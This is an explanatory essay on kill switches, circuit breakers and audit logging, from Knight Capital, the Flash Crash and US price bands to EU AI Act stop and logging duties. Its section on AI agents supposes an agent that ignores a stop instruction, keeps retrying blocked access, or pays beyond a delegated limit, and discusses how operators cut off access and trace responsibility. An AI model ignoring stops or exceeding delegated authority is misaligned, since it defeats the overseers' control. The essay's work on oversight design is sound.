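EU law requires trading firms to have both an alert and a way to stop their algorithms. Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to monitor their algorithms in real time whenever they are sending orders. Both the trader in charge and a risk control function independent of that trader must do this monitoring. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. Staff must then act "as soon as possible", but the article sets no time limit.

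Knight Capital's router made about 1,480 trades a second on average. If an alert had appeared after five seconds and someone had stopped the router 30 seconds later, about 52,000 trades would have gone through. Assuming losses built up at an even rate, the firm would have lost about $6 million. That is a serious accident, but it is only 1.3 per cent of what Knight actually lost, so a late stop can still be well worthwhile.

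Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all trading venues, including orders from its clients. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one algorithm's orders without cancelling the rest.

Cancelling orders does not reverse trades already made, and a faulty program can send new orders a millisecond later. Article 14 of the European Commission's rules separately covers shutting down the program and requires firms to test these arrangements every year. The kill function would have been of little use against a fault like Knight's, which kept producing new orders, unless the firm had also cut off the router.

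### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known automatic halt lasted five seconds, during the Flash Crash, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash with staff of the SEC. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes their findings of 30 September 2010.

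According to those findings, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 p.m. An E-mini is a future whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought some of the contracts and then began passing them rapidly to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. (US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over deceptive orders in the same market.)

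At 2:45:28, software at the futures exchange CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010) said the pause had let traders enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. In later testimony, CME Group pointed out that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause, while the share market, which had no such control, kept falling.

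That comparison is the best evidence that the pause worked, although it comes from the company that ran the pause and concerns a single event. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but that its members worried five seconds might be too short after major news. Software can replace its orders in that time, but a person can do little more than notice that something is wrong.

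In the share market, many automated trading systems had switched themselves off. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with placeholder bids that nobody had expected to use, and some shares traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2.40 p.m.

Cancelling trades afterwards is a poor substitute for halting trading in time. An investor who had sold at 61 per cent below the earlier price got the shares back, but one who had sold at 59 per cent below did not. A buyer might also have resold the shares before learning that the purchase had been cancelled.

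### Halting the whole market

The United States already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but it did not trigger. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, explains why. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell about 9 per cent, short of the first threshold of 10 per cent. That threshold also stopped applying at 2.30 p.m., two minutes before the selling program started.

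Regulators had raised the threshold after an earlier halt that few people thought necessary. The first circuit breakers followed the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow lost 22.6 per cent in a day. They halted trading when the Dow fell by a fixed number of points, which became a smaller percentage as the index rose. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 350 points, but that was a fall of only 4.5 per cent when the market reached it on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour, then prices dropped again and reached the second trigger, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

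The present rules use percentages of the S&P 500, recalculated daily. They apply alongside "limit up-limit down" (LULD) price bands for individual shares, which the exchanges introduced in 2013. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes these bands.

| Control | Threshold | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 down 7% from the previous close | 15-minute halt, only before 3.25 p.m. |
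| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 down 13% | 15-minute halt, only before 3.25 p.m. |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 down 20% | Halt for the rest of the day |
| Band for large companies' shares and some funds, above $3 | 5% either side of the recent average price | No trades outside the band; possible five-minute pause |
| Band for most other shares above $3 | 10% | The same |
| Band for shares from $0.75 to $3 | 20% | The same |
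| Band for shares below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | The same |

The level 1 halt stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. On 16 March it came one second after the market opened. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Quoted prices became steadier after trading resumed, but the index fell further on all four days. Nobody can observe what would have happened on those days without a halt.

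More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped automatically, but CME staff halted its futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. The people involved had joined the call before the threshold was reached and knew exactly what to do, so a minute is a good result for a human step in an automatic process.

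Critics of circuit breakers say a threshold can act as a magnet, because traders who fear being locked in rush to sell before the market reaches it. An SEC advisory subcommittee cited China's experience of this effect in 2016 and proposed returning the threshold to 10 per cent. The Working Group found no such effect in 2020. On 11 March the index fell 6.07 per cent and then turned back, and on the halt days it settled at levels unrelated to 7 or 13 per cent. This is reasonable evidence against a strong magnet effect, though it comes from a single fortnight.

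### Price bands for single shares

A price band blocks individual trades priced too far above or below the average of the past five minutes and lets the rest continue. For a large company's share averaging $25, the 5 per cent band runs from $23.75 to $26.25.

If the best offer to sell drops to $23.75, or the best bid to buy rises to $26.25, a "limit state" begins. Traders then have 15 seconds to accept or cancel the orders at that price. If they don't, trading in the share pauses for five minutes.

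This design uses a different control for each timescale. The band blocks a bad trade at once, the 15 seconds let software fill a passing gap in the market, and the five minutes give people time to look for news or a fault. Studies cited in the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) found that over 90 per cent of limit states ended in less than five seconds. The LULD Plan Operating Committee reported that 97,195 limit states led to 10,763 pauses in 2025, up from 8,787 the year before. The committee, which consists of the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator FINRA, saw no need to change the bands. The counts alone do not show how many pauses were useful.

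A wide price band allows trades at prices far from what a share is worth, but a narrow one repeatedly interrupts trading when there is good reason for the price to move.

Some US exchanges are about to extend trading through the night, when fewer people are trading, and have chosen different rules for those hours. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) allows price bands of 20 per cent between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., with a planned start on 6 December 2026. The bands are measured from both the official close and the last standard-size sale as of 7.45 p.m. If a share closed at $50 and that last sale was at $55, it could trade overnight between $40 and $66. The share's main exchange may order a halt, but reaching a band does not trigger one automatically. A halt lasts for the rest of the night, so that trading resumes when there are more buyers and sellers.

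### What went wrong on 24 August 2015

The price bands had their first severe test on August 24, 2015, when share prices fell steeply at the opening. Trading was halted 1,278 times that day, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of those halts, 1,058 were in just 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that trade like shares and hold a basket of other investments.

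A market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, values such a fund by adding up the prices of the fund's holdings. Many of those prices were missing that morning. According to the SEC staff's summary in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its S&P 500 stocks by 9.35 a.m. Halts elsewhere removed more prices and made it harder for market makers to offset their risks. Many reduced their offers to buy, so the funds' prices fell further and trading in them halted again.

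Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016) give the NYSE's own assessment in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*. They say the pauses protected some investors from extreme prices, but that "the sheer number and rapid-fire nature" of the pauses made the market less transparent and slowed the recovery. Market makers also told them that the automatic risk limits required by the Market Access Rule had restricted their buying. Those limits protected each firm, but in a general fall they removed buyers when the market needed them.

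How much the late openings contributed is disputed. Wilson and colleagues call them at most a secondary factor, noting that a large fund holding only Nasdaq shares also traded too cheaply, although all its holdings had opened on time. The NYSE had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the example shows that missing opening prices cannot explain everything.

The late openings also kept the market-wide circuit breaker from triggering its 7 per cent halt. The S&P 500 index counted every unopened NYSE share at Friday's closing price, which was three days old, so it showed a fall of 5.2 per cent at worst. The largest fund tracking the same companies fell 7.8 per cent.

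Exchanges had more trouble restarting trading than stopping it. ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, said that the bands had halted trading effectively but that the exchanges had not coordinated their rules for reopening. NYSE Arca, where most of the funds were listed, reopened them through an auction whose price had to stay within a set range. If buyers and sellers could agree only on a price outside that range, a fund could reopen at the wrong price and soon halt again.

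The exchanges changed these procedures in November 2017. No exchange may now resume trading in a paused share until the share's main exchange has held a reopening auction, which brings the available orders together. If the orders don't match, the auction continues and the permitted price range gradually widens.

They also fixed a flaw in the bands' timing. The bands had been twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day, and narrowing them at 9.45 a.m. set off pauses by itself. More than a fifth of all limit states and pauses came in the next five minutes. The SEC approved normal bands from the opening, even though past data suggested that the number of ordinary shares entering a limit state in the first 15 minutes could rise from 1.3 to 5.5 a day.

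In the halts of March 2020, funds on exchanges that extended their reopening auctions were less likely to pause again within half an hour than funds on an exchange that did not. However, the exchanges list different funds, so the new auctions may not account for the whole difference.

### Slowing every trade

A halt interrupts trading only in an emergency. Some market designs instead slow every order, mainly to stop the fastest traders from profiting merely by being first.

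IEX, which became a US stock exchange in 2016, sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre about 38 miles long, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Suppose IEX holds an investor's order to buy at the midpoint between the best prices on all exchanges, and the midpoint falls from $10.00 to $9.99. Without the delay, a fast trader who saw the change before IEX did could sell to the investor at $10.00. The delay gives IEX time to receive the new prices, which do not pass through the coil, and to reprice the order.

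Opponents argued that a deliberate delay made IEX's displayed prices less dependable, because a price might change before an order to trade at that price arrived. US rules required exchanges to make their displayed prices immediately available. In 2016, the SEC decided that a delay of less than a millisecond was short enough to meet this requirement.

The coil's 350-microsecond delay is far too short to help people supervise trading. It also delays every order equally, so the number of orders per second stays the same. Knight's router would have started trading 350 microseconds later and then continued at 1,480 trades a second.

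Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, proposed a larger change. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. When news changes what a share is worth, a market maker races to withdraw its old price while many others race to trade against it. The market maker usually loses, and recovers the cost by offering every investor slightly worse prices. The economists found that the median duration of price gaps between the E-mini and a matching fund fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. Faster trading changed who won the race, but a typical gap remained about as profitable.

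One proposal would replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, 100 milliseconds, then find the single price at which supply meets demand and carry out all the trades at that price. A trader who is 0.1 milliseconds faster than a rival would benefit only when news arrived in the last 0.1 milliseconds of a batch, which is one-thousandth of the time. The rest of the time, traders would have to compete by offering a better price.

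One objection is that batch auctions would work badly if only one exchange used them. While orders waited for the auction, the same share would keep trading elsewhere, and investors who wanted an immediate trade would leave. A regulator might have to impose the change on every exchange at once, and exchanges that earn money from selling fast connections have little reason to adopt it voluntarily.

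Ten auctions a second would still be too fast for a person to watch, but software could examine all of a firm's orders in a batch together before any of them traded. This could catch a fault that isn't visible in any single order. US exchanges already use much slower auctions of this kind to restart trading in a share after a pause.

### When stopping is dangerous

Trading can usually stop for five minutes without injuring anyone, but some systems, such as an automated car travelling at 130 kilometres an hour, are less safe if they suddenly switch off than if they keep running. UN Regulation No. 157, the international standard for automated lane keeping, therefore requires a managed stop. The car signals the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car waits at least ten seconds, unless there is a severe failure, and then performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", slowing to a standstill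 with its hazard lights on.

The regulation generally limits planned braking to 4 metres per second squared. From 130 kilometres an hour, the car would travel about 360 metres during the ten seconds and another 160 metres while braking. Its sensors, steering and brakes must keep working for all of that distance, even when other parts fail.

Stopping a system partway through a transaction can also cause a loss. Suppose a trading firm has bought €10 million of shares and has an order waiting to sell futures that would protect it if the market fell. Its kill function cancels every waiting order, including that one. If the market then drops 3 per cent, the firm loses €300,000 that the futures would have offset. Article 14 of RTS 6 addresses this by requiring a firm to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the orders and positions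 left over.

Database designers solved a simpler version of the problem by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. A bank moving money between two of its own accounts can reverse the withdrawal if the deposit fails. Reversal doesn't work once an outside party has acted, since software can't recall an email or force a hotel to reinstate a room. To stop safely, the system then has to finish the remaining steps or make up for the completed ones, such as by paying a refund.

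### Stop functions for AI agents

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state for each kind of system, so the provider has to decide what counts as one. Many AI agents, including ordinary ones that book travel or answer a shop's customers, fall outside the high-risk list.

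Other rules depend on what the agent does. An investment firm that lets an AI agent trade by algorithm must comply with RTS 6, including its kill function requirement, whatever technology the agent uses. In the United States, the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends that organisations have ways to override or deactivate an AI system that departs from its intended use, and that they assign responsibility for doing so. The framework is voluntary and sets no general time limit for stopping a system.

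An operator can work out its own limit from how fast harm builds up. Suppose a shop's faulty agent pays an undeserved refund of €40 every two seconds. If an alert takes five seconds and a manager then takes five minutes to respond, the agent will have paid out about €6,000. An automatic halt at €1,000 would stop it after 25 refunds. If the shop limited the agent to one refund a minute, it would lose about €200 before the manager acted. Few customers would mind waiting a minute, so a delay often matters less for an agent than for a trading program. But the limit allows only 1,440 refunds a day, so a busy shop would build up a queue.

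The stop has to work even if the agent ignores it. Withdrawing the agent's passwords and access keys takes effect at the shop's payment system, whereas a typed instruction to stop works only if the agent reads and follows it. The operator must also stop any other agents or scheduled tasks that this one has started. Giving each agent its own access key helps the operator identify which agent is responsible for an action, which is also why RTS 6 requires firms to link every order to an algorithm.

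Cutting off an agent's access can leave a task half done. If an agent loses access after cancelling a traveller's hotel but before booking the new one, the traveller has nowhere to sleep. The operator could reduce this risk by making the agent book the new room before cancelling the old one, or by letting a stopped agent complete a short list of approved steps and nothing else. If an agent is deleting files or sending out private data, the operator should cut off its access immediately, because even one more step may do harm.

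## Deciding what the system must record

After a shop shuts off a faulty refund agent, it still has to find out which customers the agent paid and why. It can use only what the software recorded at the time, because nobody was watching and missing records can't be added later. The designer therefore has to decide in advance which events to log, in how much detail, which clock to use for timestamps, and which person and software version to link each event to. The log also needs protection against alteration, a retention period (how long it must be kept), and someone responsible for keeping it.

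### Which events

Completed actions are the obvious events to record. For decades, US securities regulators relied on records of completed trades, which brokers supplied on request, first on blue forms and then, from the late 1980s, as "electronic blue sheets". The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) points out that blue sheets contain nothing about orders that a trader changed or cancelled.

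Spoofing shows why that matters. Suppose a trader who wants to buy 1,000 shares cheaply first offers to sell 50,000, with no intention of selling. Other sellers see the large offer and lower their prices. The trader buys the 1,000 shares and cancels the offer. Blue sheets would show one ordinary purchase. To see the manipulation, an investigator needs the cancelled order. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders across US stock and options markets, includes it because the CAT records when a broker or exchange receives, passes on, changes, cancels or carries out an order.

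Even a record of every order in the market can omit failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied races to trade at outdated prices, which batch auctions are meant to discourage. Ordinary order-book data list the orders waiting at each price and the resulting trades, so they include the winner's trade. They omit the losers' orders, which arrive too late to trade and expire without entering the book. They also omit a market maker's late attempt to withdraw the outdated price.

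The three economists obtained the messages from the London Stock Exchange, including its replies to failed requests. The data covered about 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015. An average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, roughly one a minute, and the most common race lasted between 5 and 10 microseconds. Races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. An average race was worth about £2, but the economists estimated that races cost investors around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, assuming other markets resemble London's. Races had been going on for years, but researchers could not count them because the usual data left out the losers' failed requests.

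The same gap can occur with an AI agent. If an agent tries ten times to open a payroll file and the system refuses each time, a log of completed actions would show none of the attempts. Yet the refusals may be the earliest sign that the agent is malfunctioning or that someone is manipulating it.

Recording everything in a fast market is expensive because there are so many records, even though each one costs very little. The CAT's 2016 plan included an estimate of 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the database took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. Its original 2025 budget was $248 million, or about $1.60 per million events at the 2024 volume.

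Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after its sale and monitor its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. Providers of other systems must decide which events to log to serve the Act's purposes.

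### A debugging log and a record made as evidence

Most software already keeps logs, mainly so that engineers can find faults. When the shop's agent pays a refund, the log might show that the request took 212 milliseconds and produced no error. An engineer can tell from this that the payment system worked, but a court or regulator would want to know whether the agent was allowed to make the payment, which the log entry doesn't show.

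*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reviews more than 25 existing log formats and finds that each covers only part of a decision. One piece of software may record the output of a machine learning model, another the business rule that used it, and a third the health of the servers. If nothing links these entries, an investigator has to guess which ones belong together. The paper proposes a single record for each decision, with six groups of information. The table applies these groups to the refund.

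| Group | What the record would contain for a refund | What an ordinary debugging log might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The customer's claim and the order data the agent used | A request number |
| Logic | The refund rule and the model, with their versions | The name of the program |
| Boundary | The other systems that took part, such as the payment service | The response time of each service |
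| Quality | How confident the system was, and any missing data | Errors and warnings |
| Human override | Who changed or approved the decision | Usually nothing |
| Time | When each step happened, with proof against later changes | A time from the server's own clock |

The human override entry could have narrowed the dispute over how long Cigna's doctors spent on each denial. It would log when each doctor opened a claim, whether they looked at the patient's file and when they signed. That would settle how long each review took, but not whether the judgment was medically sound.

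Tallam (2026) draws a similar distinction for AI agents in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. In this architecture, one component decides whether the agent may act, and four sets of controls carry out the decision on the network, user identities, devices and data. All five contribute to a single record. Tallam argues that companies should design this record for auditors, regulators and incident investigators from the start, instead of attaching compliance labels to ordinary logs.

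Full records take up space and time, so Solozobov suggests three levels. Every decision would get a small record with reliable timing, decisions that cross a threshold would get more context, and high-stakes decisions would get the complete record. This works well for a trading firm that mostly fears large errors, but less well for a benefits agency that underpays 50,000 people by two dollars a week, because no single payment would cross a sensible threshold. The agency would have only the small records, so these should include the amount and the version of the formula. It could also keep full records for a random sample of payments.

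Both designs need more testing. Solozobov estimated from other systems' published speed tests that existing logging methods could handle the records. Tallam built the decision-making core of the other design. It took less than ten microseconds per decision and let investigators reconstruct the evidence in every trial, but Tallam has not yet tested the whole system with a live agent. Solozobov's schema records what went into a machine learning model, what came out and who had authorised its use, but neither design records how the model arrived at its output.

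### Whose clock

Investigators can put records from different systems in order only if the systems' clocks agree closely enough. Clock synchronisation means keeping each clock within a stated margin of a common time.

Suppose firm A's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and firm B's runs 50 milliseconds slow. A sends an order at 10:00:00.000, and its log shows 10:00:00.050. B sends an order 90 milliseconds later, and its log shows 10:00:00.040. B's order appears in the logs as 10 milliseconds earlier than A's, although A sent its order first.

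If each clock may be wrong by up to *e* in either direction, two clocks can differ by up to 2*e*. The logs then prove which of two events came first only if the recorded times are more than 2*e* apart. The last column applies this to Knight Capital's router, which made about 1,480 trades a second.

| Permitted error of each clock | Recorded gap needed to prove the order | Trades by Knight's router in that time |
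|---|---|---|
| 1 second | More than 2 seconds | 2,960 |
| 50 milliseconds | More than 100 milliseconds | 148 |
| 1 millisecond | More than 2 milliseconds | 3 |
| 100 microseconds | More than 0.2 milliseconds | Fewer than 1 |

Extra decimal places do not make a timestamp more accurate. If a clock is 50 milliseconds fast, its timestamps will be 50 milliseconds ahead even if recorded to the nearest nanosecond.

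The 50-millisecond figure comes from US rules. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC's proposal of November 2026 would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of the federal time standard. Clocks used only for manual orders and for allocating shares between accounts could be off by up to a second. Firms would have to check their clocks before the market opened and again during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. The CAT plan already requires brokers' clocks to be within 50 milliseconds and exchanges' clocks to be within 100 microseconds.

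If each broker's clock can be off by 50 milliseconds, two brokers' logs may be useless for working out the order of events in a very short crash. The clocks could differ by 100 milliseconds, which is four times as long as the 25-millisecond crash that Johnson and colleagues described.

In 2025 the EU replaced its rule on the accuracy of clocks used in trading. A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025) reports that the new rule, Delegated Regulation 2025/1155, was published on 3 November. According to a recital on Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, the accuracy required depends on a firm's activities and the speed of its systems, to spare slower firms unnecessary cost. The previous rule followed the same principle. WatersTechnology's *ESMA’s ‘Final Countdown’ to MiFID 2 Targets Time Synch, Data Disaggregation* reported that the EU's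 markets regulator had proposed a limit of 100 microseconds for that earlier rule, partly so that firms could check whether a better price had been available at the moment of a trade.

Even with clocks that accurate, investigators could not tell which order came first in the London races if each firm recorded its own orders, because a race of 10 microseconds is far shorter than 200. Aquilina and colleagues could put the messages in order because the exchange had timestamped them all as they reached the edge of its system. Investigators should therefore prefer timestamps from a point that both messages passed through, if there is one.

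Sometimes an investigator can work out the sequence of events without relying on clocks. A broker must send an order before the exchange can receive it, even if their logged times suggest the reverse. The CAT uses identifiers to link each step in an order's life to the next, in what its plan calls a "daisy chain". These links establish the sequence within one order but not which of two unrelated orders came first, so comparing firms still requires accurate clocks.

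### Which person and which version

Knight's staff increased the firm's losses by removing the new code from the servers where it was working. If a log had recorded the code version and server for each order, anyone checking it would have found the faulty server within seconds.

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats a log without this link as one of five ways to fail the AI Act's logging duties. The other four are missing types of event, missing fields, keeping logs for less than six months, and recording by hand or only from samples. The fields it calls mandatory include the operator's identity and a reference to the input. This list of fields is sensible, but for most systems it requires more than the Act's text does.

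Identifying the responsible person is harder when one agent gives work to another. Suppose a finance manager is allowed to pay approved suppliers up to €10,000. The manager lets a planning agent spend up to €5,000, and the planning agent passes the task to a payment agent that may pay only three of the suppliers. If the payment agent sends €6,000 to one of the three, that exceeds the planning agent's limit, although the manager could lawfully have made the payment.

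Tallam notes that existing access controls typically check only the most recent caller, here the payment agent. The proposed record would keep the whole chain and calculate the authority left at the end as whatever every member of the chain is allowed to do:

*A* = *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ *A*₃.

An investigator could then see that the €6,000 payment broke the second limit and ask who had let the planning agent pass on a task of that size.

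A record that identifies people also creates a privacy risk. The CAT's original plan called for customers' social security numbers, names and addresses. Now a broker converts the social security number into a code, and a separate database converts that code into another. Regulators can follow one customer's trading across several brokers without seeing a name. Part of the conversion must stay secret, because if it were all public, a computer could quickly convert all billion possible nine-digit numbers and find the one that matches a given code.

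It can also fail to connect one person's trades. The SEC acknowledges that a foreign customer who shows different identity documents to different brokers may receive several codes. When regulators need a name, they generally have to request it through the blue sheets, and firms normally respond within ten business days. One industry group told the SEC that a single response could contain hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. If that is right, removing personal data from the CAT has moved part of the risk to an older, less secure system.

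### Recorders in vehicles

Who was responsible for what a car did may depend on whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation No. 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to have a data storage system for automated driving, which records changes of control. The event data recorder covered by US rules is a different device that records the physical details of a crash.

| Choice | US event data recorder | UN automated driving recorder |
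|---|---|---|
| What starts a record | An airbag firing, or a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds | Switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and similar events |
| Detail | Speed, braking and other measurements before and during the crash | The type of event and, for some events, the reason |
| Clock | Time relative to the crash | Date and time, accurate to one second |
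| Who was driving | Outside the required data | Clear from the changes of control |
| Software version | Outside the required data | Identifiable for each event |

The US rule applies only to vehicles whose makers choose to install a recorder, although nearly all new cars have one. It originally required five seconds of data before the crash, with two readings a second. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator decided to raise this to 20 seconds and ten readings a second, because five seconds of data often left out the start of a driver's attempt to avoid the crash. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 18 metres between readings at the old rate and less than 4 metres at the new one.

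The UN recorder's clock is much coarser than those used in trading. A car can hand over control and crash within the same second, so the regulation requires the record to show the order of events that share a timestamp. All the events come from one car, so the correct order is enough to show who had control at the moment of impact.

Investigators need data from both recorders. If a car brakes too late, the crash data show when the braking started, and the control data show whether the software was responsible for the braking. To find out why the software braked late, investigators would also need a record of what its sensors detected, which only the manufacturer might have.

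### Protecting the record against alteration

A company that faces a large claim has a motive to change its logs, and so does an employee who made a mistake. The usual technical safeguard is a hash chain. A hash function turns any record into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the record produces a completely different string. In a chain, each hash also depends on the one before:

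*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁),

where *r*ₙ is the new record and *H* is the hash function. If someone later changes the fifth record, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of all the records that follow.

This makes changes detectable but doesn't prevent them. Someone who controls the entire log can alter the fifth record and recalculate every later hash so that the chain looks intact. The company can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator or a notary service. If it sends one every minute, nobody can secretly change a record more than a minute old. At Knight's rate of trading, the most recent 89,000 or so trades would still be unprotected.

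A hash chain also doesn't show whether a record was true to begin with. Solozobov makes this point about a well-known design that Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey published in 1999. The design exposes changes to anything logged before an intruder took over the computer, but the intruder can still delete records or add false ones from then on. Comparing the records with someone else's is a better defence against false entries. For example, a trading firm that invents an order will find it hard to fake the exchange's receipt as well.

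The last records before a failure are often the most useful, but a computer that crashes may lose them. Software can reduce this risk by recording each action before taking it and the result afterward. An entry without a result shows investigators where the system stopped. This adds a short delay before each action, which would matter to a firm competing over microseconds but hardly at all to a shop paying refunds.

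Permanent records can conflict with data protection law, which sometimes gives people a right to have their data erased. Solozobov describes this problem in logs that use a blockchain, whose entries nobody can delete. One solution is to keep personal data in an ordinary database and put only its hash in the permanent log. The company can then delete the data without breaking the chain, though it can no longer show what the deleted data contained.

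### How long to keep it

Retention periods vary with the cost of storage and the type of record. Amendments that the SEC approved in 2026 let the exchanges delete CAT data after three years, options market makers' quotes after six months and some intermediate processing data after 15 days. RTS 6 requires firms that use high-frequency trading to keep their order records for five years. The UN recorder in a car must have room for 2,500 entries, which the drafters took to be about six months of use, and overwrites the oldest when it is full.

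The EU AI Act also sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs. Article 19 applies it to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or sell them under their own name, for the logs they control. Article 26(6) applies it to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so six months, the only figure the Act gives for logs, will sometimes be too short.

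Six months is a very short time to keep logs from a system that does harm slowly. If a benefits formula has been wrong for three years when somebody notices, an agency that kept logs for only the minimum period has lost five-sixths of the evidence. Driouich and colleagues tested software that finds gaps in companies' descriptions of their logging, and it identified every retention period below six months, though the test covered only nine AI systems. That check just requires comparing two numbers, but someone who knows how slowly the harm would appear has to decide whether six months is enough.

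Storage costs are a poor reason to delete a slow system's records. An agency that makes weekly payments to 50,000 people produces 2.6 million payment records a year. At a thousand characters each, they take up about 2.6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Privacy is a stronger reason to delete them, but the agency can often protect it by removing names while keeping the amounts, dates and formula versions.

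The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes public benefits, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as machinery and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, amending legislation that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, defers these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A benefits agency has good reason to start logging before the duties apply, because otherwise it may have no usable records from earlier years.

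### Who holds the record

A firm that keeps its own logs understands them best, but it also has the strongest motive to get rid of them. When an event involves many firms, someone has to combine their logs. The CAT is the largest attempt to do this in a fast market, and its history shows how much trouble the choice of who keeps the logs can cause.

Before the CAT, US regulators had several separate records. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2010) lists the main ones as the blue sheets and three other systems: one set up by the brokers' self-regulator in 1996, one introduced by the New York Stock Exchange in 1999, and one for options exchanges from 2000. Their formats differed, and investigators often could not match an order in one system with its continuation in another.

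In *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, Schiffrin (2025) calls the Flash Crash the impetus for the CAT database and says that the SEC needed months to reconstruct the crash, largely because it lacked the data and tools. Schiffrin works for Better Markets, an advocacy group that defends the CAT. The SEC proposed the database only 20 days after the crash, which suggests that its staff had already been working on the idea.

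In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator to build the database. It approved their plan in 2016 and reporting began in 2020, but the exchanges did not declare the system complete until July 2024, fourteen years after the crash. Firms now report each day's events by 8 a.m. the next day. Regulators get the raw data a day later, and the corrected and linked version by 8 a.m. on the sixth day after the trade. That is too slow to stop a crash, but much quicker than the months it took in 2010.

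According to Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, the SEC had expected the database to cost at most $65 million to build, but it cost $518 million. Running it cost nearly $200 million a year, against a forecast of at most $55 million. The SEC attributes the overruns mainly to unexpected growth in trading and quoting. After several cuts, the 2026 budget was about $156 million.

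In 2023 the SEC approved a formula that charged a third of the cost to the exchanges and the self-regulator, and two-thirds to brokers. But the exchanges could pass their share on to brokers through fees. The American Securities Association, a trade group for financial firms, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the formula in court.

On 25 July 2025, in *American Securities Association v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit set the formula aside as arbitrary. The law firm Sidley explains that the original plan intended the exchanges to pay part of the cost, which would have given them a reason to control it. The SEC had also relied on a 2016 economic analysis that no longer matched the real figures. The court delayed the effect of its ruling by 60 days and left the database running. It did not decide whether the CAT itself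 was lawful.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) introduced a revised funding model for the Consolidated Audit Trail on 16 March. Eight days later the same two challengers, the American Securities Association and Citadel Securities, went back to the court. In the association's *ASA, Citadel Securities File Lawsuit Challenging SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail Funding Order*, its president also attacked the "Orwellian customer ID" that the database gives each investor.

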